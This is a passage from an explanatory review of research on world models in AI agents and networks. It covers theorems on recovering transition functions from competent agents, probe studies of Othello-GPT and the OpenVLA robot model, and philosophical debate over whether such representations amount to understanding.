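A complete transition function doesn't determine what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. In one of Nayebi's examples, a hidden coin toss sets the next state, 0 or 1, whichever of two actions the agent takes. In another, the second action reverses the result. Both actions lead to each state half the time in both examples, so the transition functions are identical. But if the agent took the first action and reached state 1, the second action would have led to state 1 in the first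 example and state 0 in the second.

### Agents that are competent in places

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, object that no single failure rate covers all of a real agent's goals. They consider deterministic agents that act only on the current state and the goal. Suppose such an agent is 1% less likely than the best policy to achieve some goal. If a longer goal requires achieving the first one 69 times, returning to the start each time, the agent's chance of success falls below half of the best possible. With enough repetitions, its shortfall relative to the best policy exceeds any fixed failure rate below 1.

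This is consistent with the original theorem, which holds for a fixed depth. The theorem's proof needs good performance on only a small set of goals, about one per attempt for each transition, and the repeated goal may not be among them. The two results support each other, because the agent that overestimated N's chance of working also had to fail once the goals were long enough. But the objection weakens the claim that long goals allow arbitrarily accurate recovery, since an imperfect agent may not remain competent at the depth required.

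Lu and colleagues propose assessing one transition at a time. If an agent's failure rate is at most δ on goals about that transition with N attempts, and δ is below 0.5, the error is at most

1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

For P = 0.5, 25 attempts and δ = 0, this comes to 0.02 instead of 0.1. But with δ = 0.1, the second term alone is 0.03 for any number of attempts, so the original bound is tighter after about 240 attempts.

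Their procedure certifies a transition by checking the agent's choices against the true probability, or a good estimate of it, so it can be used to audit an agent in a known environment but not to discover unknown dynamics. In a maze with 625 states, they placed a key and a door at certified transitions, and the agent reliably fetched the key and unlocked the door. When they placed a pen and paper at transitions that had failed certification, the agent often got stuck in loops. This agent, too, planned with a model estimated from random walks.

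Another theorem in the paper shows that if a policy does badly at a set of goals in the real environment, one can construct a false transition function under which it would do well. Someone who saw only the agent's choices and assumed it was competent could therefore infer the wrong transition function, so competence needs independent evidence. Competence is difficult to check because δ depends on the best possible success rate, which depends on the true transition probabilities.

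Richens and colleagues anticipate part of this problem, noting that if one assumes only that the agent does well according to its own model, the same algorithm recovers that model, accurate or not. That result may be more useful for predicting the agent's behaviour.

### Networks trained to predict

A low prediction loss isn't evidence of the competence the theorem requires. A network trained on the coin-tossing agent's actions can reach the lowest possible loss, but the theorem doesn't apply to it because it takes no goal as input and has no failure rate on goals.

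The same is true of a network that perfectly imitates one fixed policy. Even if the recorded expert could achieve every goal, records of its behaviour under one goal wouldn't show what it would have chosen under the others. They would also leave out most state-action pairs, as in the earlier example of an expert on the grid.

The taxi networks come closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, because each prompt includes a destination. But reaching a destination is a single subgoal, which makes the depth 1, and the theorem gives no useful bound at that depth. The shortest-path network, which nearly always produced valid routes despite its poor map, therefore doesn't contradict the theorem. To apply the theorem, researchers would have to train a network on goals with several subgoals and alternatives, then measure how often it achieved them.

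The proof also depends heavily on the choice of goals. Asking an agent to bet on whether N will succeed more than seven times in ten is close to asking for the probability directly. An agent could be excellent at reaching locations without ever having to make such a bet. Richens and colleagues expect that other sets of simple tasks would also be sufficient, but they leave finding them to later work.

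The theorem also does not show that an agent uses the transition function. A table listing the best action for every goal and history would satisfy all the assumptions, and an experimenter could compute the transition probabilities from its entries. But an agent could look up its actions in the table without predicting the next state. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a world model, not that the agent plans with it.

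The theorem allows a model-free method such as Q-learning to produce a general agent, provided that the finished policy contains the information about the transition function. This affects how to read the paper's claim that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. The paper's more cautious claim, that training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment, follows more directly from the proof.

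The method can also miss knowledge that an agent has. If an agent has an accurate internal model but plans badly, its choices may give wrong estimates, while a probe of its activations might still find the model. Richens and colleagues accept that probing may succeed in such cases, although they elsewhere criticise evidence from probes and edits as potentially circular.

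## What the results say about whether a model understands its environment

An agent that looks up every action in a table can satisfy the conditions of the theorem by Richens and colleagues, but few people would say that it understands its environment. Philosophers and machine learning researchers disagree about what more it would need. The phrase "model understanding" adds to the confusion because it can also mean how well researchers understand the model. For example, a researcher can fully understand a 36-row table without believing that it understands the grid.

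### Representation as evidence of understanding

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, ask whether language models have beliefs and desires, and start with whether they represent the world at all. They collect five conditions from philosophical theories of mental representation:

- the system's internal states carry information about the world
- those states cause its behaviour
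- its reasoning with them resembles ordinary human reasoning
- relations among the states mirror relations among the things they stand for
- the states arose through a selection process, such as evolution

They argue that language models meet all five conditions. Othello-GPT is their main example for the first two, because probes could decode the board from its activations and editing that encoded board changed its moves. Training counts as selection because it keeps weights that reduce the loss. A sceptic might object that a network has only memorised its data. They reply that this matters for only some of the conditions, because memorised facts also carry information.

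Suppose a network reads the moves of the agent that never bumps into walls. Probes find the agent's cell, neighbouring cells have similar activations, and changing the represented cell from 5 to 6 removes W from the predicted moves. This network meets every condition except perhaps the one about reasoning, but it may not represent where W leads from cell 5. The reasoning condition comes closest to requiring a transition function. Goldstein and Levinstein have doubts about their own example here, because Othello's rules work like a grammar that allows some moves and forbids others, so modelling them may not amount to having a causal model. They also think beliefs and desires require stable dispositions to act, and they find the evidence for such dispositions inconclusive.

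Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, treat understanding something as grasping how its parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels of it. On the grid, a network would have conceptual understanding of cell 5 if it used the same internal feature for that cell however the agent got there. It would have state-of-the-world understanding if it tracked the agent's current cell or had learned individual facts, such as that N leads from 5 to 2. It would have principled understanding if it had a compact mechanism that produced these facts, such as a rule that N moves the agent up a row unless something is in the way.

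Their main example of principled understanding is a small transformer trained to add numbers modulo 113. It first memorised its training examples and got new sums right only after about 10,000 passes through them. It computed those sums by treating numbers as rotations around a circle. By this standard, a table with all 36 rows is not principled understanding, even though it is the grid's complete transition function. The networks that learned every transition in their data but almost none of the withheld ones also lack principled understanding.

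Beckmann and Queloz credit Othello-GPT with state-of-the-world understanding. They consider the objection that a classifier could also find jet streams in a climate simulation that has no variable for them, though nobody would say the simulation understands them. They reply that Othello-GPT's internal board is linearly decodable, is laid out like the real board, and affects the network's moves. The effect on moves is the strongest of these arguments. The layout is weaker evidence because, as they acknowledge, probes trained on random projections of the moves showed a fainter version of it.

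### Criteria that avoid the word "understanding"

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg think asking whether a network "understands" its input only leads to misunderstandings. They instead ask whether a simple function, such as a linear probe, can compute a simplified state of the world from the network's activations. The state must also be "learned" and "emergent", meaning it can't be just as easy to compute from the input or the output. It is "causal" if some aspect of the output depends on it.

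The agent that never bumps into walls shows how strict this is. Its row and column are a linear function of the input, because its moves add up. The output also identifies the cell, because each of the nine cells has a different set of available moves. The network's representation of the cell is therefore neither "learned" nor "emergent", even though the network predicts this agent well by tracking the cell. If the agent sometimes bumped into walls, its moves would no longer add up to its position. On a larger grid, the output would no longer always identify the cell, because many inner cells would share the same four moves. Othello is a better test in both respects, because which discs flip depends on the rest of the board and different boards can allow the same moves.

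Zhu's much broader definition covers any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. The same network easily meets this definition, so two researchers could agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether the network has a world model.

### Correct transitions without an explanation

Gupta and Pruthi (2025) argue in *Beyond World Models* that a system whose world model tracks every state and predicts every transition could still lack human-level understanding. They don't claim that AI can't understand.

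One of their examples, from Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641, a certain domino never falls. A model of the dominoes can trace this to neighbouring dominoes that don't fall either, but the real explanation is that 641 is prime. Similarly, someone can check every step of a proof without seeing why the steps come in that order, or picture electrons jumping between orbits in Bohr's model of the atom without knowing that Bohr introduced the jumps to explain why atoms emit light only at certain frequencies.

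The nine-cell grid has a similar example to the domino one. If an agent starts in cell 1 and makes 100 moves without bumping into anything, it can't end in cell 2. A network with the full transition function could establish this by working out which cells are reachable after each move. But it's true because every move changes the cell's number by 1 or 3, so the agent alternates between odd and even cells. This alternation follows from the 36 rows together, but isn't written in any one of them.

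One reply is that the network could also represent "odd" and "even" as states. Gupta and Pruthi answer that if researchers can always add a more abstract state, no failure will count against the world-model account, and all of the explanation will come from the added states. This seems avoidable if researchers specify the abstract state in advance, then test whether a network uses it on a larger grid that was not in its training data.

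Gupta and Pruthi's standard for understanding is also demanding. A driver who knows every street in Manhattan understands the street network in an ordinary sense, even without knowing why planners laid it out that way. They accept that other accounts of understanding may fit world models better.

### What researchers can predict about the model

A more practical test of whether researchers understand a model is whether they can predict what it will do in new situations. Suppose a researcher studying a network trained on the nine-cell grid has a probe that finds the agent's cell, an edit that changes it, and an extracted graph with all 36 rows correct.

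The probe results give reason to expect that the activations will also encode the taxi's cell on new routes similar to the tested ones, but little reason to expect that the network will make good moves. Probes could usually locate the taxi from the activations of the network trained on shortest paths, but that network seldom recovered from a detour.

The edit supports a more useful prediction, that if the network represents cell 5 as cell 6, its next move should suit cell 6. That prediction holds only while the network relies on this representation, and Othello-GPT seems to rely less on its board representation late in the game. Beckmann and Queloz expect such mixtures of sophisticated mechanisms and cruder shortcuts to be common in language models, so a mechanism found on one set of inputs may not operate on another.

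The graph predicts the behavior of a planner that uses it, which may be quite different from the network's behavior. Núñez-Molina and colleagues extracted models that planned correctly over lengths at which some of the original networks failed, so predictions based on the extracted models would have overestimated those networks.

If someone then removed the wall between cells 5 and 6, the probe, the edit and the graph would be of little help in predicting what the network would do, because they describe its behaviour in the old grid. The researcher would have to test whether the network continues as if the wall were there or adjusts after reading a trajectory in which E leads from 5 to 6.

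### State-transition vectors in a robot model

*Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) looked for a transition function in a much larger model, with 7 billion parameters. OpenVLA takes a camera image and an instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm. It was trained to imitate recorded robot actions, not to predict what would happen next.

The researchers used 400 episodes of simulated tasks, with 66,931 steps in total. They averaged the vectors for all the patches of each image into one embedding, e_t, and defined the state-transition vector as

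Δe = e_{t+K} − e_t,

where K was 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. They then trained linear and non-linear probes to predict this difference from OpenVLA's activations at step t. Predicting e_{t+1} itself would have been too easy, because it is almost the same as e_t.

Across four sets of tasks, the best probes explained 9% to 18% of the variance one step ahead and 52% to 67% thirty steps ahead. All 123 probes with a positive score passed a test against shuffled labels, which rules out chance but little else. Probes trained on the activations also beat a better baseline, a probe trained on the current embedding, in every comparison. In an early version of OpenVLA, the embedding sometimes predicted better, which suggests that further training added predictive information to the activations. Molinari and colleagues conclude that OpenVLA has an internal world model, by which they mean one that includes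 transitions.

The comparison with the baseline doesn't fully support that conclusion. Averaging the patches discards much of the information about where things are in the image, whereas OpenVLA computes its activations from the separate patches. The activations could therefore outperform the baseline because they describe the current scene better, while the probe learns how such scenes usually change.

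The probes also predict what happens under the robot's own policy, not what a chosen action would do. The expert that always walks 1 E 2 S 5 S 8 E 9 will be two rows down and one column to the right three moves after leaving cell 2. A network could encode this without encoding where W leads from cell 2. Molinari and colleagues attribute the higher scores at longer horizons to noise in single steps, but the robot's task probably also determines more of the change over thirty steps than over one. They did not test for P(s'|s,a), which would have required keeping the image fixed, varying the action and checking whether the predicted change varied correctly.

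Later studies give more reasons for caution. *JEPA-VLA* (2026) describes small networks trained to predict how a task's state would change over ten steps, using only the output of frozen visual encoders. An encoder trained on video did better than two trained on still images, so vision alone may account for some of the OpenVLA probe results. Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, probed instead for a score based on whether and how soon the robot would succeed. OpenVLA's features explained 76% of the variance in this score, but the general-purpose image encoder DINOv2 reached 69% and a random projection 56%.

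The most relevant follow-up is Kim, Son and colleagues' *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts* (2026). On ordinary trajectories, their probe of OpenVLA estimated how far a drawer was open with an average error of 3.9 mm. When they moved only the drawer and kept the robot's pose fixed, the error rose to 75.9 mm, and the estimate changed by only about 15% as much as the drawer's true position. In ordinary trajectories the arm and the drawer move together, so the probe could estimate the drawer's position from the arm's pose. The arm's pose might also help predict transition vectors, though Kim and colleagues didn't test that.

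Training the probe on images that varied the drawer and the robot's pose separately, instead of on ordinary images, lowered its error on the controlled test but raised it on ordinary trajectories. OpenVLA's activations may therefore contain the drawer's position even though the first probe mostly didn't use it.

In a separate experiment with another robot model, Kim and colleagues changed the robot's starting pose. The probe's error fell from 38.8 to 30.7 mm, but successful attempts also fell, from 106 to 52 out of 128, so the probe's accuracy would have been a poor guide to success. Because the new pose also changed which movements the task required, this doesn't show that accurate representations are useless.

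### From small worlds to large models

Experiments in small worlds can show that next-token training can produce a certain kind of representation, but not how often it does so in a large model, where the data are more varied and a shortcut may reduce the loss just as well. Beckmann and Queloz compare Othello-GPT to the fruit fly in biology, and warn that a closed game with a finite board and no hidden information is very different from the wider world. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg expect general-purpose systems to have at most "local" world models, which work in some contexts and not in others. For example, a language model might track containers in a short story but lose track of them in a long one.

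Some findings from small networks also held in language models. Hiding the intermediate steps helped both Detkov and Thomson's small networks and their language models, and Yang's action maps failed in both small transformers and Qwen3-4B. These are only a few cases, and all the language models were far smaller than the leading ones.

Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, are more sceptical about large models, because nothing in next-token training forces a network to learn consistent transitions. In a game they invented, language models won about 11% of the time, while agents trained by reinforcement learning with direct access to the game's state won about 79%. They are right that next-token training doesn't guarantee consistent transitions, but their experiment doesn't show that the training method caused the gap. The reinforcement learning agents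 had both the true state and practice at the game, and either could explain much of their advantage.

Memorisation is also harder to rule out in large models. An experimenter who withholds (5, N) on the nine-cell grid knows that the network never saw its outcome, but it is difficult to be sure that a particular fact was absent from internet text. Researchers can avoid this problem by fine-tuning a large model on an invented world, as Detkov and Thomson did with family facts. This tests how the model learns new transitions, but not what it had already learned about real environments.
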